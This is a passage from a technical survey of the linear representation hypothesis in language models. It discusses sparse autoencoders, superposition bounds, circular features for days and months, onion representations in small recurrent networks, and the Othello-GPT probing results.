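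Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these features because they were easy to analyse. They also point out that in a one-layer model, the output scores depend almost linearly on the features, which makes linear features more likely than in a deeper network.

They found another reason to be cautious about using superposition to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things. Suppose each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, each feature predicts a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features, although nothing is in superposition.

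In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They used activations from the middle of the residual stream and dictionaries of 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, according to an online summary, *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*. They examined selected features by hand and used automated methods to check whether most of the others were interpretable. Willison's blog post about the study, also titled *Scaling Monosemanticity*, quotes examples including one feature for sycophantic praise and another for sarcastic praise. These features show that the method is not limited to one-layer networks, but finding recognisable features does not establish that the whole activation is a sum of them.

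### Splitting, absorption and missing information

A larger dictionary often appears to replace the features of a smaller one instead of keeping them and adding more. One of the smaller dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a broad direction for San Francisco, while the largest had separate but similar directions for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio. Researchers call this feature splitting. If a model has a definite set of features, a larger dictionary should keep those found by a smaller one, so it is unclear which of the two descriptions, if either, matches the model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) reported that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features when only the random seed changes.

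Absorption is a related problem, in which a broad feature is still learned but stays inactive on inputs where a narrower one is active. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that "animal" has the direction (1, 0) and "dog" adds (0, 1), so that a text about dogs has the activation (1, 1). Reconstructing this activation with both features incurs a penalty of 2, while a single feature that points along (1, 1) gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41. The autoencoder reduces the penalty by using the single feature, and its "animal" feature then stays inactive on texts about dogs. Absorption is therefore a reason not to treat a learned dictionary as an inventory of what the model represents. It is not evidence against the linear representation hypothesis, because the activations in this example are still sums of features.

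Autoencoders also leave part of each activation unexplained. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) found that larger autoencoders mostly do poorly on the same texts as smaller ones. The unexplained part could consist of many rare features that no dictionary has yet been large enough to include. It could instead be structure that is not a sparse sum, and only this would count against the hypothesis.

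The most damaging results for autoencoders came from practical comparisons in 2025. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoder features to detect concepts under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. The features sometimes did better than ordinary methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods gave no consistent improvement. In the AxBench comparison that year, a simple difference of means recognised concepts better than autoencoder features did, and the features scored low for steering.

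Linear probes and the difference of means recognise concepts better than autoencoders do, but this is little evidence for or against the linear representation hypothesis, because those methods also use directions. They learn from labelled examples of the concept being tested, while an autoencoder has to find its features without labels. Still, if the autoencoder's dictionary contained the model's own direction for a concept, that direction should do at least as well as a probe trained on a few noisy examples.

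Defenders reply that the tests used the wrong features from the dictionary. In Jørgensen and Hansen's study, which brought autoencoder steering close to the level of fine-tuning, features chosen only for their interpretability had surprisingly strong effects on the matching concept. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that a different rule for selecting features raised steering scores in all three models tested, with the largest relative gain in the smallest one. These results suggest that the dictionaries already contained useful directions. But choosing among thousands of directions by their effects is a form of training, so the approach differs less from a supervised method.

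Another reply, from *Position* (2025), is that autoencoders should be used to discover unknown concepts. Probes can't do this because they can detect only concepts that someone has already named and illustrated with examples.

### The price of reading features linearly

The 2022 toy model showed that a network can store more features than dimensions, but it did not show how many. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng separate two claims that Elhage and colleagues had treated together. The first, linear representation, is the sum meaning of the hypothesis. The second, linear accessibility, is a form of the probe meaning, in which each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value to within an error ε.

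Let m be the number of features and k the largest number present in any one input. Classical results on compressed sensing show that a decoder that can use any method needs a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k log(m/k). For a linear decoder, a number proportional to k² log m is enough, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove a lower bound that is nearly as large, proportional to (k²/log k) · log(m/k).

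The k² comes from interference between features. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, so when k features are present and all their overlaps have the same sign, a probe's reading is off by about k/√d. Keeping this error below ε takes about k²/ε² dimensions. For an error of 0.5, that is 1,600 dimensions for 20 features and 6,400 for 40. The log m factor is needed because, among the many pairs of directions, a few overlap more than usual.

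The bound on the number of dimensions is proportional to the logarithm of the total number of features, so going from a million features to a trillion only doubles it. Doubling the number of features present at once quadruples it. Superposition can therefore represent a very large number of concepts if each input involves only a few of them. However, the bound covers the worst combination of features. In most inputs, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, so fewer dimensions are enough if occasional errors are acceptable.

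Garg, Kleinberg and Peng also prove that the direction that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the probe that reads it. Each probe must be nearly orthogonal to the directions of all the other features, but the directions don't have to be orthogonal to one another. The familiar picture, with one direction per feature and nearly right angles between features, holds if all the vectors have lengths close to 1. The difference between a feature's probe and its direction helps explain why a sparse autoencoder often has different weights for detecting a feature and for adding it back.

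A network must compute with its features as well as store them, and computing is more demanding. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) describes a construction by Hänni and colleagues (2024) in which d neurons perform logical operations on roughly d^1.5 features at every step, and one by Adler and Shavit (2024) that comes close to d² features. With 4,096 neurons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, that is about 262,000 features for the first and 17 million for the second. Both are far more than 4,096 but far below the exponential limit for storage.

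All these results concern what is possible. They remove an objection to the hypothesis without providing evidence that trained models work this way.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, try to supply such evidence. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, and that the features' directions overlap little enough for the features to be recoverable. They then prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this list is the only efficient one. With any shorter list, some inputs take at least twice as many features to describe.

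The intuition comes from vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the combination. To describe a tree standing alone, that person would need the new word and a second one to cancel the pavement. Once trees and pavements also appear separately, it is more efficient to have a word for each. Peng and colleagues call features like "tree" and "pavement" atomic.

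Their main theorem concerns autoencoders that are too small to hold every atomic feature. A dictionary of size m is sure to include a feature if the feature is present often enough, namely if

p ≥ C · T(m),

where p is the share of inputs that contain the feature, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As dictionaries grow, they should thus keep the common features and add rarer ones.

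Peng and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features.

The first prediction is that many features in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. In the dictionaries of 4,096 features, 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the other model had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine of at least 0.7. The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different texts should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which is a weak baseline because its components have to be orthogonal and depend heavily on the data.

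The third and most surprising prediction concerns splitting. A broad feature that disappears as dictionaries grow should return when they grow larger still. Peng and colleagues found this for some features that detect the first letter of a text. The table groups texts by how they begin and gives the share of each group on which the Gemini dictionary's feature for "a" was active.

| Features in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
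|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The theory explains the dip through molecules, Peng and colleagues' term for learned directions that combine several atomic ones. An autoencoder with room for only one feature learns a general "a". With a little more room, it does best by learning "a plus b", "a plus p" and so on, so no single feature covers the whole family. With enough room, it can learn "a" and each second letter separately. Mixed features have a similar explanation. For example, one feature in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest dictionary had a separate feature for each.

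Splitting may come mostly from forcing an autoencoder to describe each input with too few features, rather than from the autoencoder's size. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many features per text as the largest one.

The theory is harder to refute than its title suggests. The constant C is unknown, so the theorem does not determine whether 70% or 20% of features should persist. Its guarantee is also weak. If feature frequency falls with the square of rank, the guarantee covers a number of features proportional only to the square root of the dictionary's size, though simulated autoencoders recovered many more. Nobody knows the real atoms, so Peng and colleagues use features from the largest dictionary in their place, and the molecules in the experiments are combinations of these features.

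Stable features could also reflect common topics in the training texts, which any reasonable method of summarising the vectors might find. The autoencoders for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 of 131,072 features at a correlation of 0.7. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share one set of atoms, but models trained on similar text could agree this much for other reasons. The researchers have not yet tested the predictions on the residual stream of a language model, which is the source of most of the evidence from probes and steering.

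## Features that are not single directions

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one amount. This suits features that vary only in strength, but it suits the days of the week less well. The days form a cycle, with Sunday as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, which no arrangement along a straight line can reproduce. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) searched for such features in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, a newer model with seven billion parameters, and found that both models arrange days and months in circles.

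### Finding the circles

Any two directions span a plane, so a two-dimensional feature is only interesting if it does not break down into two simpler ones. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into independent parts, as a location might split into latitude and longitude. It is also reducible if it splits into parts that are never active together, such as different breeds of dog. A circle does not split in either way. On a circle of radius 1, a point whose first coordinate is 1 must have a second coordinate of 0, so the coordinates are not independent. Most points also have nonzero values for both coordinates, so the two are usually active together.

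Real activations are noisy, so the researchers measured how reducible each candidate was. They rotated the plane to make its two coordinates as independent as possible, then estimated how much information they still shared. They also looked for the narrow straight band that contained the most points, since a crowded band suggests a mixture of separate features. For the days of the week in GPT-2, the coordinates still shared 0.95 bits of information, and the band contained 47.5% of the points. For typical candidates, the coordinates shared less information and the band contained more of the points.

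Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find candidate features. An autoencoder needs only two directions to describe every point on a circle, but the sparsity penalty favours learning many directions around the circle and using one or a few at a time. Neighbouring directions then have a high cosine similarity, so grouping similar directions should recover the plane containing the circle. Among 1,000 such groups in GPT-2, the ones for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two measures combined. The researchers had already picked out these three by eye, and they found few other interpretable examples. They could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

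### Friday plus four days

Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is" to find out whether they use the circles. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has the circles too but got 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so finding a circle in a model does not show that the model can calculate with it.

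For the two models that could do the task, the researchers trained a linear probe that maps the activation at the day's token to the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)),

where a is the number of the day. They then replaced that point with the point for another day and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation. When they tried points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the angle.

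Intervening in the plane that the autoencoder found without labels also shifted Mistral toward the new answer. At layer 8, the intervention lowered the original answer's score relative to the new one's to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for the trained probe. At layer 6, the same plane still gave −2.32 without retraining, while the layer-8 probe had almost no effect.

A rotation can do the sum. If Monday is day 0, Friday is day 4, and its point lies at an angle of 4 × 360°/7 = 205.7°, with coordinates (−0.901, −0.434). Adding four days turns the point by another 205.7°, to 411.4°, which is the same as 51.4°. The new coordinates are

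(0.901² − 0.434², 2 × 0.901 × 0.434) = (0.623, 0.782),

the point for Tuesday.

The relation "four days later" is not linear in the offset sense, because no constant offset works for every starting day. The offset from Friday to Tuesday is (1.524, 1.216), while the offset from Monday to Friday is (−1.901, −0.434), which points almost the opposite way. The offsets for all seven starting days add up to zero, so the difference-of-means method used for steering would give a zero vector. Each day is still linear in the probe sense, because a linear probe can recognise it. For example, the dot product with Friday's point is 1 for Friday and at most 0.623 for the other days.

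The interventions show that Mistral determines the starting day from an angle, but not that it adds by rotating. Earlier researchers did find that small networks trained only on sums of this kind use circular representations to compute them.

### Circles from word counts

The circles also appear in shallow word vectors, and *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* derives them from co-occurrence. The main assumption is that how much more often than chance two months occur together depends only on the interval between them. Four seasons are enough to see why this produces a circle. Suppose that the PMI table has a 1 for each season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce all sixteen entries as dot products:

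- spring (1, 0)
- summer (0, 1)
- autumn (−1, 0)
- winter (0, −1)

With twelve months, the table still looks the same if every month moves forward by one place. A table with this symmetry breaks down into waves. In one pair of dimensions the months go round once a year, in another pair twice, and so on. If co-occurrence falls exponentially with the interval, the size of the nth wave is proportional to

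1 / √(1 + σ²π²n²),

where σ is larger the more slowly co-occurrence falls. The yearly wave is always the largest, so the most prominent pattern is a circle. Years of history do not wrap round, and for them similar reasoning gives an open curve with smaller ripples.

The predicted shapes match those in both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of a large language model. The months still form a circle even when every sentence containing two months is removed, because the use of many other words also depends on the time of year. Word analogies also remained after a similar deletion, for a similar reason.

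*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. Statistics that stay the same under rotations of a sphere should produce a spherical arrangement. The paper uses this to explain the sphere of celestial objects that researchers had recently found in language models. Explaining a known sphere is a weaker test of the theory than predicting a new shape.

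The theory would explain why GPT-2 has circular features that it cannot use for arithmetic. Learning to predict which words occur near "March" is enough to produce a circle, whether or not the model uses it for arithmetic. The theory also implies that curved features and constant offsets can have the same origin. Korchinski and colleagues derived parallel offsets from attributes with two values, such as male and female, while an attribute that varies continuously produces a curve.

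The survey by Lee and colleagues lists several other curved representations. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported a spiral, or helix, for the numbers that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B use in two-digit addition. Lei and Cooper (2025) reported one for the periodic table in a larger Llama model. A helix combines a straight direction with a circle. As an illustration, we could place the number n at

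(n/10, cos(2πn/10), sin(2πn/10)).

The first entry tracks the size of the number and the other two track its last digit, so 17 and 27 differ only in the first entry. Adding 5 to any number raises the first entry by 0.5 and moves the point halfway round the circle. The first entry would be linear even though the whole curve is not a straight line.

### The reply that a circle lies in a plane

Chris Olah, who co-wrote *Toy Models of Superposition*, responded to an earlier version of Engels and colleagues' paper in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He conceded that the 2022 definition had mixed up the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features behave linearly. He considers the second claim the important one. It requires that features combine by addition and that making a feature more intense only scales its vector. In the 2022 paper, his team had promised an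 appendix on multidimensional features, but they never published it.

A circle can satisfy both requirements. Friday corresponds to one direction in the plane, and the distance from the centre measures how strongly Friday is present. The model adds this vector to those of other features. GPT-2's circles fit this description fairly well. Engels and colleagues found that the radius varies with a kind of intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

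They accept the reply. Their first version had the title *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), and the published title adds "one-dimensionally". They also rewrite the sum meaning of the hypothesis as

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …,

where each f is now a short list of numbers instead of a single amount, and each matrix V places that list in its own small subspace. The subspaces should be nearly orthogonal, as single directions are in ordinary superposition.

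Most evidence from probes and steering still holds after this change, because a fixed meaning such as "Friday" still has a direction. But the change also means giving up constant offsets for relations within a feature, such as "the next day", and the idea of a definite list of directions, since a circle contains infinitely many and, as Olah acknowledges, none of them is special. An autoencoder that lists "Monday" and "Tuesday" as separate features doesn't show that they belong to a cycle, and Engels and colleagues question whether its individual features are the right units for understanding a calculation.

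The revised hypothesis is also harder to refute. Every set of activations lies in some subspace, even if it is the whole space, so the claim is trivial unless the subspaces are small or the features add and scale. Researchers also need a reason to treat a plane as one feature instead of several that occur together. Olah suggested looking for continuity. If the days of the week form one feature, "midnight on Tuesday" should lie between Tuesday and Wednesday. Mistral's activations show similar continuity. Those for "very early" on a given day are shifted towards the day before, and those for "very late" towards the day after.

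### Storing a sequence in layers

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a counterexample that the reply does not cover. They trained small gated recurrent unit (GRU) networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them in order. A GRU is a recurrent network in which learned gates control how much each new token changes the hidden state. When the repetition starts, the hidden state, a single vector, has to contain the whole sequence.

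The smallest networks gave a token the same direction wherever it occurred, and used the size of its vector to record its position. Suppose that token A is (1, 0), token B is (0, 1), and the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1).

The digits of the first entry give the sequence, with 1 for A and 0 for B. A network can find the first token by checking which entry is larger. To find the second, it has to subtract the first token's vector and compare the entries again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because reading it means peeling off one layer at a time.

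No linear probe can read the second token directly. The two entries always add up to 1.11, so a linear probe can only set a threshold on the first entry. That entry is 1.11, 1.10, 0.11 or 0.10 when the second token is A, and 1.01, 1.00, 0.01 or 0 when it is B. In descending order, the values alternate between two for A and two for B, so no single threshold separates A from B.

Csordás and colleagues tested three descriptions of how a network stores a sequence by editing the hidden state and checking whether the network then repeated the edited sequence. One assumed that each position has its own subspace, and another that each pair of neighbouring tokens has one. To test the third, the onion description, they subtracted the old token's vector and added the new one's, both scaled for the position. The table shows how often each edit worked in networks of different sizes.

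| Units in network | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The onion edit also works on the largest networks, even though these have separate subspaces, so its success alone would prove little. The failure of both linear descriptions in the smallest networks is more informative. In networks with 64 units, linear and nonlinear probes that read the whole sequence at once also failed, while probes that removed each token before reading the next succeeded. The layers seem to form because the gates in a small network all close gradually over the sequence, so each token is stored at a smaller magnitude than the one before.

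In this counterexample, changing the second token from B to A always adds (0.1, −0.1), so the offset is constant and steering works, but a probe fails. This reverses the usual relation between the meanings of "linear". The counterexample also violates Olah's scaling requirement, because multiplying the vector for "A in second place" by ten produces "A in first place" instead of a more intense version of the same feature. In a 2022 appendix, Elhage and colleagues had described a similar trick, in which a network packs two numbers into one by storing them in different digits, but they thought networks were unlikely to use it widely.

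The result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis for neural networks in general, but it is weak evidence about large language models. Giving each of 30 tokens its own direction in each of nine positions takes 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 units when up to nine directions are in use at once. Networks with 512 or more units had room for separate subspaces and used them. An onion representation also allows a network to retrieve tokens only in order or in reverse. A transformer keeps an activation for every position and can attend to each one, so it has less need to compress a sequence in this way. Csordás and colleagues suspect that similar representations could still arise in transformers, which also have to fit many features into limited space, but did not test this.

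### Relations as rotations

The circle of days suggests describing relations in general as rotations instead of offsets. Freenor and Alvarez (2025) tried this in *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation*, using models that turn each sentence into a vector of fixed length, so that all sentences lie on a sphere. They studied three changes to a sentence in seven languages: negating it, making it conditional and making it more polite.

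Adding a fixed offset to a point on a sphere usually gives a point off the surface. The method therefore treats a change, such as negation, as a step along the surface. For each pair of sentences, it rotates the sphere so that the original sentence's embedding lands on a fixed reference point, applies the same rotation to the changed sentence's embedding, and records the direction and length of the step from the first to the second. It then averages these steps over many pairs. To predict the negation of a new sentence, it applies the inverse of that sentence's rotation to the average step and takes the resulting step from the sentence's embedding.

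Across languages and models, the predicted vectors had an average cosine of 0.788 with the real ones for negation, 0.780 for conditionals and 0.762 for politeness. These scores are hard to interpret because a sentence and its negation share most of their words, so their vectors may be close anyway. Neither of the two comparison methods returns the original sentence unchanged, and that check seriously weakened the results for word analogies.

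The comparison that Freenor and Alvarez did make gives little reason to prefer their method. It scored 0.97 on grammatical pairs and 0.84 on pairs that differ in meaning, while a mean difference adapted to the sphere scored 0.97 and 0.83. A single rotation applied to every sentence scored 0.99 on the grammatical pairs but only 0.67 on the others, and 0.25 to 0.62 when transferred between languages. Freenor and Alvarez see their results as extending the linear representation hypothesis to curved spaces, with paths along the sphere in place of straight lines. For short steps, these paths are almost straight, so the experiments cannot show that rotation describes these relations better than addition.

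### Who bites whom

A different problem with a plain sum of word concepts is that it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", because both add up the same three vectors. Elhage and colleagues had noted a version of this problem, in which a network given a red triangle and a blue square has to represent which colour goes with which shape, but they left it aside. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raised it again as a general question about how sums of feature vectors can represent structured data.

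Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, revive an older answer, the tensor product representation. It gives a vector to each filler, such as "dog", and to each role, such as "subject", and binds the two by multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other. Let "dog" be (1, 0), "man" (0, 1), "subject" (1, 0) and "object" (0, 1). The products, in the order dog–subject, dog–object, man–subject and man–object, are:

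- dog as subject: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- man as object: (0, 0, 0, 1)
- man as subject: (0, 0, 1, 0)
- dog as object: (0, 1, 0, 0)

If we leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, "dog bites man" becomes (1, 0, 0, 1) and "man bites dog" becomes (0, 1, 1, 0). A linear operation can read off the subject by keeping the first and third entries, which are (1, 0), or "dog", for the first sentence and (0, 1), or "man", for the second. A linear probe can recover the filler as long as the role vectors are linearly independent.

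Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula, followed by a linear map, to the vectors of existing models. For small recurrent networks that copied or reversed six-token sequences, the reconstructed vectors led to the right output 99.97% of the time. Zhang and McCoy also tested the formula on sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. It explained more than 90% of the variance in the vectors of three models built to represent whole texts. In three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it explained more than 60% of the variance in the vectors at the final full stop.

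Under the formula, changing the subject from "actor" to "linguist" replaces one bound pair and leaves the others alone, so the offset is the same whatever the verb and object are. In ModernBERT, one of the text-representation models, such offsets had an average cosine of 0.89, far above the 0.3 typical of inflections in word2vec. But the task is easier, because every pair of sentences swaps the same two words within a fixed template. It is harder in one respect, because Zhang and McCoy kept the question's own vectors among the possible answers, while most early analogy tests excluded them.

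The binding account is compatible with the sum meaning if "dog as subject" counts as a feature, because the activation is then still a sum of feature vectors. Zhang and McCoy object that natural language would need far too many separate features, and that a list of them would not show that "dog as subject" and "dog as object" involve the same animal. Their fits are weaker evidence for this shared structure than for addition. If the filler vectors have enough entries, the formula can assign any vector to any combination of word and role, so a good fit mainly shows that the contributions of the subject, verb and object combine by addition. A harder test would leave some words out of one role during fitting, then predict their vectors in that role from their use in the other role.

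The onion representation is a special case of the same formula in which each role vector has only one entry: 1 for the first position, 0.1 for the second and 0.01 for the third. One-entry vectors are never linearly independent of each other, so the small networks had to peel off one token at a time.

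## Predictions made before the result, and how they turned out

Researchers have responded to several counterexamples by changing what counts as a feature. After the discovery of circular representations, they allowed a feature to have two dimensions, and they can count "dog as subject" as a separate feature. Such changes may be correct, but a hypothesis gains more support from a result that could have contradicted it.

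A prediction is a statement made before seeing the result and specific enough to turn out false. An expectation is a looser belief about how networks mostly work, and it doesn't specify which result would prove it wrong. An explanation fitted afterwards, such as the attribute model of Korchinski and colleagues, starts from a known result. It may be true, but its agreement with that result is weak evidence for it.

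### What would count as a failure

The strong and weak forms of the linear representation hypothesis come from Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. Smith, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind, uses "atom" for a direction in activation space with a specific function in the model. In the weak form, atoms represent "some or many" of the features that networks use, and in the strong form, "all (or the vast majority of)" them.

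Lee and colleagues' survey restates the strong form with "all" features instead of "the vast majority", which makes it much easier to refute. The layered codes that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks are enough to disprove a claim about all features, but such codes would have to be common to disprove one about the vast majority.

The weak form has the opposite problem, because no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues point out that a defender can always reply that the nonlinear feature was not one of the "some" features the claim covers. Smith considers the weak form well supported, though he later said he meant only that researchers can often find a linear direction for something, and accepted that this is a weaker claim than the one he had written.

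Smith also separates the strong form from the assumption that every atom has a single meaning that people can understand. A network might use one direction to count the steps of an internal procedure, and nobody could work out its meaning from the input and output alone. Failing to find an understandable direction therefore doesn't refute the strong form. A network could also follow a rule without representing it anywhere. Many small mechanisms might together move a knight correctly in chess, though none of them contains the rule. In Smith's view, a mechanism that clearly does something useful but is hard to describe in terms of atoms would be evidence against the strong form.

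Lee and colleagues propose to test one feature at a time, in a named model and layer and on a fixed set of inputs. A claim must also say whether the feature is present or whether the model uses it. The feature is linearly present if, for some matrix W and constant b, the average error of

W h + b

on those inputs is no more than a chosen tolerance ε, where h is the activation. If the error is the share of inputs that a probe misclassifies, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 95% accuracy. The model uses the feature if changing its representation in h changes the output in the way that a real change in the feature would. The two claims that *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* separates, linear representation and linear accessibility, both concern presence, so neither establishes use.

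This definition makes each claim testable but narrow. A successful test for gender in one layer of Llama 2 has no bearing on sentiment in another layer, whereas the original hypothesis was interesting because it covered features that nobody had yet examined. The definition also doesn't specify when the feature and the tolerance must be chosen, so a researcher can choose them after seeing the probe's accuracy and be certain to pass.

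Lee and colleagues describe a statistical test by Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that a linear model of attributes such as age and occupation fit embeddings better than it did when the attributes were shuffled. A result like this can rule out chance, but a nonlinear description might still fit better.

### A network trained on Othello moves

The best-documented prediction concerns a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a 64-square board. When a player encloses a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the enclosed discs change colour. A single move can change discs far away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

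In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only input was the sequence of squares where the players had placed discs. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

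Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. The linear probes were wrong on at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% to 28.9% for an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to as little as 1.7%, but their error on the untrained network was still about 26%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this information. Using gradient descent, they edited the activations until the nonlinear probe's output changed for one square, then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. They counted an error for each illegal move among the top predictions and each legal move missing from them. The average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model therefore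 used the information, although linear probes could not read it. They concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### What researchers expected beforehand

In March 2023, Nanda's *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* reported that the network does represent the board linearly. Linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

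Nanda writes in the post that, before this result, he had leaned towards thinking that the model represented simpler features linearly and that the nonlinear probe computed the board from them. But he had also taken the successful edits as moderate evidence for a nonlinear representation, and he thinks the result could have gone either way. He recorded this expectation only after he knew the answer.

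According to Nanda, Chris Olah made a firmer commitment and "pre-registered" a prediction that the probe was doing a calculation on top of a linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the paper by Li and colleagues, thought the representation was truly nonlinear. Nanda learned of the discussion only later and gives no date or exact wording. As he reports it, Olah specified the network and the kind of outcome but not the feature, so several different discoveries could have confirmed his prediction. The disagreement shows that the answer was not obvious to experts.

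Nanda made the most specific prediction partway through the work. He had noticed a neuron in layer 5 that responded to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another, but on alternate moves it responded to the reverse. He then wrote in his notes that linear probes might be failing because the game is turn-based and the network doesn't track black and white at all. He trained new probes only after writing this. The idea came from studying the same network, but not from the new probes' results. He specified the model and the feature, and poor probe accuracy would have counted against the prediction.

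A small example shows why the old labels hid the linear structure. Suppose that an activation has two entries. The first is 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. The second is 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. Then the four possibilities are:

- black disc, black to move: (1, 1)
- black disc, white to move: (−1, −1)
- white disc, black to move: (−1, 1)
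- white disc, white to move: (1, −1)

A disc is black when the product of the two entries is 1, and no straight line separates the black discs from the white ones. But on black's turns the first entry alone gives the colour, and on white's turns it does so with the sign reversed.

Nanda therefore trained one probe on black's turns and another on white's. Both were almost perfectly accurate, although he made the task easier by leaving out the first and last five moves of each game. The two probes' directions were nearly opposite, as expected from the example. A probe trained on one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's once he swapped the probe's labels.

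### Accuracy and edits with the new labels

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison more systematically, using every layer and 1,000 held-out games. Wattenberg had not initially expected the result.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest accuracy in any layer | Highest accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
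| Linear | Black, white, empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

The 75% is about what a probe would score if it recognised empty squares but could not tell black from white. In Li and colleagues' data, always answering "empty" is right about 53% of the time. Guessing the colour of the remaining 47% would add about 23.5 points, for a total of 76.5%.

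The control using an untrained network is less convincing. Nanda and colleagues got 34% to 37% accuracy from linear probes on that network, but 61.8% by always choosing each square's most common state. A well-trained probe should at least match the second figure, so the control does not show how much of the accuracy with the new labels comes from training the network.

The edits are better evidence that the network uses these directions. Nanda first reversed an activation's component along the "mine" direction for a single square. In the few games he tried, the predicted moves changed largely as they should, but he had to adjust the strength of the edit and called this the weakest part of his work. Nanda and colleagues then tested 1,000 cases, adding the appropriate direction at each layer, such as the "mine" direction for a square to turn an opponent's disc there into the current player's.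 The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient-based edits. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, also found a linear representation of opposing pieces that affects the network's choice of moves.

### Whether the new labels rescued the hypothesis

The obvious objection is that Nanda changed the feature after a linear probe had failed. If researchers may do this as often as they like, a failed probe can never refute the hypothesis. A researcher could even define a feature as "the value of the seventeenth entry of the activation", which a linear probe reads perfectly in any network. Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged the problem before the Othello results appeared, writing that whether a representation is linear "depends on what you consider to be the features", and that even a nonlinear code can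 be seen as a linear representation of "more exotic features".

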